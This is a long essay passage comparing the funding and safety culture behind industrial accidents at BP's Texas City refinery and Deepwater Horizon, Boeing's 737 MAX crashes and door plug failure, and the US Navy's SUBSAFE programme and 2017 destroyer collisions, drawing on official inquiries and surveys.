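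The injury rate affected both pay and oversight. Cost-related targets determined half of the refinery's bonuses and safety a tenth. In 2003 BP removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula, and in 2003–04 the injury rate was the formula's only safety measure. The share of those tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, a decline the refinery's process safety manager linked to the change. BP's safety vice-president for refining said executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not because its injury rate had improved.

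Many people at the refinery did not share these executives' complacency. In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Both warnings predate the accident, so they are good evidence about the culture. Staff complained to the consultants about both money and management. They described a lack of people, training and inspections, and said that managers rewarded production and meeting budgets above all else.

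### The Baker Panel's five refineries

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. It was asked to assess the safety culture and management of BP's five American refineries, not to explain the explosion. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, sent engineers to inspect safety systems at four sites and relied largely on another auditor's inspection at Texas City. In May 2006, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors also completed the panel's survey of 65 statements about process safety.

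The table gives the percentage of favourable answers from BP employees whose jobs probably involved process hazards.

| Refinery | The culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | Workers bother to report minor process incidents | Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 95 | 77 | 83 |
| Carson | 86 | 54 | 80 |
| Whiting | 87 | 62 | 69 |
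| Texas City | 72 | 47 | 56 |
| Toledo | 67 | 56 | 54 |

The refineries clearly differed, although they all belonged to the same company. Staff at Cherry Point described a small, close-knit workforce whose managers listened to them. But the panel also found signs of overconfidence there, and it found complacency about serious hazards and tolerance of unsafe practices at all five sites. It had no figures from other companies for comparison. The survey also took place 14 months after the explosion, so the Texas City answers may reflect the accident and BP's response to it. A fire killed two workers at Toledo in 2022, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects it to Texas City, but one fire 16 years after the survey is not enough to show that such surveys predict accidents.

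Carson's history shows why money and culture are difficult to separate. The refinery had a poor safety record in the 1990s, when another oil company, ARCO, owned it. After three serious incidents in 1998, its manager made clear that he would not tolerate another, encouraged staff to report problems and persuaded ARCO to pay for repairs. Many workers credited him with transforming the refinery, but he had changed its culture and its budget at the same time. He later became BP's vice-president for refining, and Texas City's managers briefed him on their budget cuts and the consultants' findings five weeks before the explosion.

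### How the investigators weighed money and culture

The Chemical Safety Board blamed both budgets and the refinery's culture for the Texas City explosion. It put cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure first among its findings about the organisation. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the board, accepted that every company must control its costs. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, she objected to cutting safety and maintenance budgets at an old plant without examining how this affected the risk of a disaster. BP had not formally reviewed the safety effects of its cuts, and federal rules did not require it to.

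The Baker Panel was more cautious about the role of money, saying it did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety work to save money. But it found that the company had not always provided enough resources or used them well, and that head office had overloaded the refineries with new initiatives. It put more emphasis on leadership, especially BP's mistaken belief that a falling injury rate meant that process safety was under control. Because the panel had instructions not to assign blame for past events, its caution is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm.

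BP rejected the Chemical Safety Board's view of the cuts. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, a spokesman said the company's own investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause. The Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) lists the four critical factors in that investigation: the overflow itself, the way staff carried out the start-up, the control of work and placing of trailers, and the design of the vent. The list does not explain why BP still had the vent or why the operator was alone and poorly trained, both of which resulted in large part from past budget decisions.

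BP's analysts had given a better explanation in 2002, when they wrote that staff at Texas City accepted cost cuts without challenge and did not speak up when the cuts made the plant less sound. The cuts had shaped the culture, which then made further cuts easier. BP was not short of money, and its executives chose how much to leave at the refinery, so the shortage there resulted from their priorities. A larger budget for the whole company would probably not have helped, but more money for the refinery could have paid for a flare and a second operator if its managers had spent it on them.

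### What more money bought at Texas City

BP spent far more after the explosion. In late 2005 it announced that it would invest $1 billion in Texas City over five years. It had shut the whole refinery that September as a hurricane approached, and kept it shut for six months while engineers inspected the equipment. BP said it would not restart any unit until everyone working on it was confident it was safe. Managers told the Baker Panel that staff now believed production would no longer come before safety. In January 2007 BP promised to carry out the panel's recommendations, according to Reliable Plant, a trade publication.

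The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had fined BP $21 million after the explosion and required it to correct more than 300 violations. In October 2009 OSHA proposed a further fine of $87 million, then the largest in its history. It cited 270 failures to make the agreed corrections and 439 new violations, many involving systems for relieving dangerous pressure. BP disputed the findings. In August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected faults and to spend at least another $500 million on safety at the refinery.

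The first billion dollars may have had some effect despite the second fine, since decades of neglect take time to repair and inspectors examining a plant more closely will find more faults. But after four years of higher spending, BP had still not finished work it had promised a regulator. OSHA's threat of another penalty may have done more to get that work finished than the original pledge.

### The test on the Deepwater Horizon

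On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well reached the *Deepwater Horizon* and exploded, killing 11 workers. Oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate. It reported in January 2011, and its Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit, published a more technical account the following month.

The crew had finished drilling and were preparing to leave the well for another rig to use later. A column of heavy fluid, known as mud, helped hold back the oil and gas. Before replacing much of it with lighter seawater, the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. They ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching whether it rose again. The pressure rose several times, once to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the cement had failed. But a second pipe showed no flow,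 and some of the crew attributed the pressure to the weight of the mud above. BP's managers on the rig accepted this explanation, which the Commission found made no sense. The crew then removed the mud, and the well blew out that evening.

Neither BP nor Transocean, which owned the rig, had a standard procedure for interpreting this test, and government rules did not require one. BP's managers on the rig did not ask engineers on shore for advice before accepting the result. Asking would have taken almost no time or money, but repeating the test or repairing the cement would have taken time, and the well was already about six weeks late and $58 million over budget.

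The Commission listed decisions that had increased the risk, and most of them had saved time. For example, BP sent home a team that could have tested the cement with instruments, saving several hours and a fee of $128,000. BP's plan called for this test only if mud had escaped into the rock during cementing, and the crew had seen no sign of that. Bartlit said he had found no case of anyone knowingly choosing money over safety. The Commission criticised BP for having no reliable way to check whether a decision that saved time also made the well more dangerous. BP had likewise cut the budget at Texas City without formally reviewing the risk.

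Managers had again taken reassurance from injury figures, which did not measure the risk of a blowout. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

### Whether the second accident is a fair test

There is a good objection to using *Deepwater Horizon* as evidence that BP's spending failed. BP had pledged its $1 billion to a refinery, and repairs there could not have prevented a blowout at a well drilled by a different division. Two contractors also made serious mistakes. Transocean, which supplied the rig and most of its crew, had not passed on to the crew the lessons of a similar near miss in the North Sea four months earlier. Halliburton supplied the cement, and its laboratory tests had suggested that the mixture was unstable. The Commission concluded that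 the problems extended across the industry, which also counts against blaming the accident on a culture peculiar to BP.

The objection applies less to BP's promises to change how the whole company managed safety. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive in 2007, said he would focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. Those promises covered drilling as well as refining, and BP, not its contractors, decided how to complete the well.

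BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, had three serious incidents in 2000. Grangemouth and Texas City were both part of BP's refining business, so comparing them avoids the problem of comparing two divisions. BP's own investigators blamed too much attention to short-term costs at Grangemouth, and British regulators told the company to measure process safety separately from injuries. The chief executive promised that BP would learn from the incidents. Yet the Chemical Safety Board later found that several managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons, and BP went on paying bonuses at Texas City for a low injury rate.

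## Boeing: the 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 door plug failure

Boeing, like BP, was a rich company that tried to keep costs down in the areas where it later had accidents. Its 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, with larger and more efficient engines. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing then reorganised its safety work. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts.

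### What Boeing could afford

Boeing's accounts show that it spent about $41 billion on share buybacks and about $16 billion on dividends from 2013 to 2018, when most of the MAX's development took place.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX, gives some idea of what a safer course would have cost. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing agreed in December 2011 to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Even the larger sum is less than 1 per cent of what Boeing gave its shareholders in those six years.

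Boeing risked more than the Southwest penalty, which it could easily have paid. It might also have lost orders if pilots had needed a simulator course. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and it told other airlines too that their pilots would not need the course. In 2015 its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

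Managers also looked for savings within the MAX programme. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. The next year they rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA that a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule, much as NASA had sent its managers a countdown screensaver before the *Columbia* accident.

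### How MCAS became dangerous

The MAX's engines and their position on the aircraft made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

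Michael Teal, the former chief project engineer of the 737 MAX programme, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective" of the programme. Boeing recognised early on that MCAS put this objective at risk. In June 2013 its employees agreed to describe the software as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

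By then Boeing had evidence that pilots might not cope with a malfunction. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or their pilots. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share those documents with the FAA.

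MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether this left it vulnerable to a single failure, but the company kept the design. In March 2016 Teal and the head of the MAX programme approved a change that gave the software more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The aircraft needed this change to meet the FAA's rules on stalling, but Boeing did not then reassess what would happen if a sensor failed. Teal later said that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

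Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training pilots on a computer instead of in a simulator, and estimated that the training would take about two hours.

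Boeing had another chance to notice the danger in June 2016, when MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who kept countering the software could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated repeatedly and pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

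The alert for disagreement between the two sensors also did not work on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but planned to correct the software only in 2020, and by the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. It drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it. Sending the notice would have cost almost nothing, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why Boeing did not send it.

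### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they must act independently of the company in this work. They have some stop authority, since they can refuse to find that an aircraft meets the standards. AI labs also assess their own products, but usually without a regulator's rules on independence.

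The committee found four instances in the MAX programme in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all of these failures broke the rules. One employee accepted the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim, and another agreed to postpone the repair of the sensor alert. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about it.

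The best evidence about Boeing's culture is a survey the company conducted in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX and two years before the first crash. Of the responding employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA, Boeing's regulator, had similar problems. In a draft survey from February 2020, 49 per cent of the FAA employees who responded believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43 per cent thought the agency delegated too much to industry. More money might have let the FAA do more of the checking itself. But its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and hiring more experts would not have prevented that.

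### The case against blaming Boeing alone

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is accusatory, but its main evidence about MCAS comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records, and from interviews with the managers responsible.

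Lion Air's mistakes contributed to the first crash. A mechanic fitted the faulty sensor the day before, and on the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down until the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser, as an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told them to do. The captain did not record that they had cut the power, so the crew of the flight that crashed did not know what had worked. Such mistakes explain less about the second crash, because the Ethiopian aircraft had no known faults.

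The FAA could have grounded the MAX between the two crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency said it did not have enough data to justify a grounding, which again placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the aircraft.

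A shortage of money at Boeing is therefore a poor explanation for the crashes. The company had chosen to sell the MAX as an aircraft that needed little new training, and the committee shows that this aim affected both what managers would pay for and what they told the FAA. Production pressure describes the problem better than complacency, because several employees had identified the danger. Teal's ignorance of the system he approved is closer to complacency, although he said he had relied on his engineers.

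### Safety reforms on paper

Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019, and the company put all its engineers under the chief engineer and opened Speak Up, a confidential reporting system. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, to be "small". In a 2015 settlement with the agency it promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted the airliner division's system in 2020.

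Congress ordered an independent review of these arrangements. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* appeared in February 2024, after a year's work. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. The panel had been working for ten months when the door plug blew out, so hindsight probably affected its review less than it affects most accident inquiries.

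The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees could not explain the safety management system or their part in it. The documents were complex and kept changing. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. Many employees doubted that the Speak Up reporting system was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them into the system. Some managers could also be asked to investigate reports from staff whose pay and promotion they decided.

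In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from its design engineers to protect the unit's more than 1,000 staff from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against staff through pay and the rankings used for temporary lay-offs. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses in 2022, whereas safety had made up 10 per cent at BP's Texas City refinery.

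The panel asked Boeing for evidence that it put safety above all other priorities and found none that matched the company's claims. The panel based this conclusion largely on its judgement of interviews and documents, without the same measurements from other manufacturers. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also saw some progress, including better training and a scheme in which employees taught safety methods to their colleagues. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in a short statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

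### Four missing bolts

The door plug failure began with a routine repair at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers opened the plug so that others could reach damaged rivets beside it, which meant removing four bolts. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed. Nobody created the record, someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. Over the following flights the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch until it came free, and eight people suffered minor injuries.

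Investigators said even one bolt could have prevented the door plug blowout (Michigan Public, 2025). They never found out who closed the plug. Workers rarely opened door plugs, and none of those with experience of it were on duty when their colleagues opened and closed this one.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the removal procedure. The instructions were unclear, and Boeing had known of compliance problems for at least ten years. Its safety management system, still under development, did not identify the risk. The NTSB also criticised the FAA, whose audits had missed the repeated violations.

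### What the loss of experienced workers explains

The NTSB also cited Boeing's "ineffective change management" during a period when its workforce became less experienced. The FAA's expert panel attributed part of the loss of experience to seasoned manufacturing and engineering staff who left or retired during the pandemic. The panel considered the ODA unit's current staff sufficient but warned that their experience was declining. With fewer senior engineers, those who remained had more certification work and less time to train newcomers. Interviewees told the panel that experienced people were leaving and not being replaced, and that the FAA team overseeing Boeing had a similar problem.

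The loss of experienced workers deserves as much weight as the explanation based on culture. An experienced mechanic could probably have managed with poor instructions, because they would know that an open plug meant bolts had been removed and a removal record was required. A newcomer needed clear instructions or someone to ask, and on those shifts had neither. The loss of experience also helps explain why the accident happened when it did, since the instructions had been causing trouble for a decade. Boeing's finances had also changed, with losses every year from 2019 to 2023 and the dividend suspended in 2020. Even a rich company cannot replace a workforce's experience quickly, though better pay might have persuaded more people to stay.

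But the Renton factory had problems before the pandemic. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, told the 737's general manager that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality, and wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson later testified that he told the manager the military would halt production in such conditions, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing instead raised production further and brought back retired employees to keep the lines moving.

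Boeing could not have kept every worker who left during the pandemic, but it could decide how fast its less experienced workforce built aircraft. It could also have rewritten the instructions and made sure someone who knew how to close a door plug was available. These measures would have cost money or slowed deliveries. Inexperience made the mistake more likely, and managers had failed to adapt the work to it.

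### Whether the reforms worked

Kelly Ortberg became Boeing's chief executive in the summer of 2024. A year later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that he had made many safety improvements but that more remained to be done (OPB, 2025). After the blowout, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025. The strongest official sign that the factories have improved came in July 2026, when the FAA, having spent eight months reviewing production and quality, again let Boeing itself certify each new 737 MAX and 787 as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

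Details of an earlier failure emerged that September. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Renton and at the plant in Wichita, Kansas, that made the fuselages. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed an inspector in the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the inspector had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The 2021 reorganisation had been meant to prevent such interference. The fine was the largest the law allowed, but Senator Richard Blumenthal said Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business.

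The violations took place before Ortberg arrived, so they do not show whether his changes have worked. The FAA's decision in July is more recent evidence, but it is only as reliable as the agency's oversight. In 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how the FAA handled two incidents in 2023 in which an engine safety device filled 737 MAX aircraft with smoke. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* reports that the FAA followed its policy, but that the board that decided how to respond did not address all the concerns of the agency's own accident investigators. The inspector general is also auditing how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

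## The US Navy: submarine certification and the 2017 ship collisions

NASA, BP and Boeing are known for their accidents, so their histories cannot show how often organisations with tight budgets or overconfident managers avoid accidents. The US Navy allows a comparison within a single service. It has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, a safety programme it created in 1963. But in the summer of 2017, two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships within ten weeks, killing 17 sailors.

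### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, contains the Navy's best reconstruction. At least one pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface, probably because moisture had frozen in the compressed-air pipes and blocked them.

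The *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those joints were below standard, which implied that the submarine had more than 400 bad ones. The shipyard already had the equipment and people who could use it, so the schedule seems to have limited testing more than money did.

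### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident. The programme covers only the risk of flooding and a submarine's ability to recover from it. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers identify the parts of each submarine that affect flooding or recovery, and SUBSAFE's strict rules apply only to those parts.

To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", which means weld forms, test results and other records signed by the people who did the work. It will not certify work without these records, however good the work is. After certification, anyone who opens a protected system must record what they did and sign to confirm that they restored it. Boeing required a similar record for its door plug, but nobody noticed that the record was missing. Under SUBSAFE, a reviewer has to collect the records before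 the submarine can go to sea.

Three separate offices take part in this decision. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements, and only it can approve an exception. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work. Any of the three can halt certification until the others have resolved its concern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired this separation.

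Auditors check a sample of the records and equipment on each new or overhauled submarine, and they periodically audit the shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. Everyone also attends annual training, where they watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. At NASA, by contrast, support for the extra safety work after *Challenger* faded within a few years.

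NASA was studying SUBSAFE shortly before it lost *Columbia*. Its report, dated 20 December 2002, four weeks before the shuttle's last launch, listed the Navy's independent checks and sparing use of waivers among the programme's key features (NASA 2002). The study came too late to affect the decisions about foam, but it suggests that NASA's leaders already had some doubts about their own arrangements and knew of a working alternative.

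### Sixteen losses, then one

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified in 2003, it had lost only one more, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, confirmed that after 50 years the Navy had still not lost a certified submarine.

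The Navy had not certified the *Scorpion*. Sullivan added that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but that claim is less certain, because the Navy's inquiry never established why the submarine sank. A cautious count should include the *Scorpion* as one loss in the programme's first 40 years.

The comparison with the years before 1963 also makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should. Many of the earlier losses involved much older and simpler submarines, and only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, or about one every six years. At this slower rate, the Navy would have lost about seven more submarines by 2003. The improvement is therefore still large, although better designs and more experience with nuclear submarines probably account for some of it.

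### Complacency while the budget was growing

SUBSAFE's standards slipped in the 1980s. The Navy ordered a review of the programme in 1984. Audits then found discrepancies, and several protected components failed. A group of senior engineers concluded that there was "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat requirements as goals and become lax about tracking changes to each submarine.

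The Navy was not short of money at the time, because President Reagan was funding a rapid expansion of the fleet, so complacency can develop even in a well-funded programme with a good safety record. But the Navy discovered the problem without losing a submarine, because it had kept looking for faults while nothing was going wrong. It made the safety and quality assurance office independent in 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began.

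### Cost, and the cuts of the 1990s

Sullivan did not tell Congress what SUBSAFE cost. The programme clearly needs experienced engineers, auditors and shipyard time, all of which came under pressure after the Cold War. According to a late-1990s article published by the Naval Submarine League, the submarine force's budget fell faster than those of most other parts of the Navy. The Navy planned to cut its attack submarines from almost 100 to no more than 50 by 2003.

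The submarine force's budget and workload shrank together, whereas NASA had tried to carry out all its plans with less money. The submarine force also saved on maintenance but, unlike BP at Texas City, it first checked whether this was safe. For four years engineers collected and analysed data on the condition of parts that crews and shipyards took apart for routine maintenance between overhauls. The Navy then lengthened the interval between overhauls from 43 to 70 months for two classes of submarine. By 1995 the interval for the newer Los Angeles class was 120 months. Two serving submariners wrote the article in defence of their force's budget, so their assurance that the savings did not affect safety calls for some caution.

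Staffing was a greater worry. In 1998 the command that runs SUBSAFE began recruiting to replace an ageing workforce. It hired over 1,000 engineers, but so many others left that it gained only 300. Sullivan, the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical standards, told Congress in 2003 that compulsory cuts were still causing difficulty. He was concerned about the command's ability to support and oversee submarine construction and maintenance adequately in the near future, even though the Navy had lost no certified submarine during a decade of cuts.

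### The *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*

On the night of 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing a crowded shipping lane off Japan. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) reports that lookouts failed to distinguish between two nearby ships, and that the team tracking traffic was inattentive and unaware of the container ship *ACX Crystal*. The officer giving steering orders froze. Nobody on either ship tried to radio the other, and the *Fitzgerald* began to turn only 30 seconds before the collision, which killed seven sailors. The crew members on watch had already worked a full day that started at 6 a.m.

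On 21 August USS *John S. McCain* was approaching the Singapore Strait before dawn. The larger team that the Navy uses in confined waters was due to start at 5 a.m., but the captain had postponed this to 6 a.m., partly to let the crew rest. When the helmsman had trouble controlling the ship, the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. The crew mistakenly transferred the steering to the second sailor's console too, and the helmsman reported that the steering had failed, although it worked throughout. They then slowed one propeller without realising that the other was still running at the higher speed, which made the ship turn more sharply. At 5.24 a.m. it crossed in front of the tanker *Alnic MC* and the two ships collided, killing ten sailors.

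Three people on the *McCain*'s bridge, including the sailor who took over the throttles, were on loan from USS *Antietam*, which was under repair after running aground in January. Two of the three had received their qualifications for the *McCain* on the day they arrived, without any new test. Nobody had posted instructions for transferring control between the consoles.

### Fewer sailors and no time to train

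The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had been warning about these problems for two years. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, summarised its findings for the Senate a month after the second collision. The Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, but it still kept about 100 deployed overseas, so each ship spent more time on operations. Its plans set aside 26 per cent of US-based cruisers' and destroyers' time for training, but none for those based in Japan, whose crews had to train when they could between other tasks.

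By June 2017, 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by the crews of Japan-based cruisers and destroyers had expired, up from 7 per cent in January 2015. The Maritime Executive reports that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates in seamanship, the skill that failed in both collisions. The Defense Department had told the GAO in 2015 that the Navy was "well aware of the risk" of basing ships overseas and had accepted it to meet commanders' requests. The department had since implemented only one of the 14 recommendations that Pendleton listed.

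The Navy had also reduced its crews in the early 2000s to save money, without analysis to support the cuts. Some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week, and the shortage of sailors helped cause the fatigue on these ships. The smaller crews could not keep up with maintenance, and the GAO found that the resulting costs exceeded the savings on pay. The Navy could therefore have afforded larger crews.

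### A fleet that could not say no

The Navy's reviewers gave more weight to culture. They described a "can-do" attitude that made officers accept every mission, and found that many sailors on Japan-based ships believed their captain could not refuse one. The fleet had cancelled 84 training events because of operational demands. When certificates expired, officers had to write a plan to reduce the risk. In almost all of these plans, they blamed a lack of time to train and proposed to reschedule the training. The ships kept sailing and mostly did well, which encouraged headquarters to trust its earlier decisions.

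The command structure in Japan made this easier, because the same commanders were responsible for preparing ships and for sending them on missions. Nobody independent checked the certificates. The U.S. Navy's reviewers recommended having a separate group maintain, train and certify the ships in Japan, and cancelling all existing plans for expired certificates until inspectors had examined each ship. These changes would give the surface fleet some of the separation that SUBSAFE had introduced for submarines.

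The reviewers said that funding for the readiness of Japan-based ships had not contributed to the accidents, except through the shortage of sailors. But they blamed tight budgets elsewhere in the Navy, which left too few ready ships in the United States to share the work. A second inquiry, the Strategic Readiness Review, similarly found that leaders had relaxed standards "to meet operational and fiscal demands" (U.S. Navy, 2018). Both were Navy inquiries, and the Navy had an interest in attributing the accidents partly to a lack of ships, but Pendleton's figures on ships and deployments support them on this point.

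The Navy could have refused missions without spending any money, but it would have had to tell regional commanders that fewer ships were available. Congress could also have paid for more ships and sailors. Because the number of missions and the number of ships stayed the same, crews had to train and sleep less.

### Crews since 2017

The Navy combined the findings of these and other reviews into 117 recommendations and had carried out 91 of them by early 2019 (U.S. Navy, 2019). It has had much less success in crewing its ships fully. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that surface ships had 8 per cent fewer enlisted sailors in October 2016 than the number needed according to the Navy's workload studies, and that this shortfall had grown to 15 per cent by September 2020.

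Much of this increase came from a more honest count of how many people ships needed. The Navy redid the count after the collisions and raised the figure for a destroyer by about 10 per cent. The GAO's data imply that between 2016 and 2020 the average surface ship's requirement rose by about 30 enlisted sailors, while its actual crew fell by about 15. A lack of funding explains a little more than half of the gap between required and actual crew. The Navy had not funded about 9 per cent of the positions it needed, and another 6 per cent were funded but vacant.

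Sailors were still short of sleep. The GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 67 per cent of officers in key watch positions slept five hours or less a day during their last deployment, and only 14 per cent got the recommended seven. The estimate is based on 143 officers, but sleep also averaged only 5.4 hours in a Navy survey with over 10,000 responses. Most ships had by then adopted fixed watch schedules so that crews could sleep at the same time each day. This did not help much, because they had as much work as before, and 88 per cent of officers worked on ships that did not keep to the recommended limit of 12 hours' work a day.

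The GAO was still reporting the same problems in 2023, when the Navy was preparing a 15-year plan to fill its crews, according to Military Times (2023). A later GAO review found that the Navy had completed four of the eight recommendations from 2021. In November 2023, ships and submarines had 70,705 enlisted sailors and needed 84,379, a shortfall of 16 per cent (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The shortage of experienced sailors may be worse, because the Navy's data counted some junior sailors as filling posts meant for senior ones, according to gCaptain.

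### How fair the comparison is

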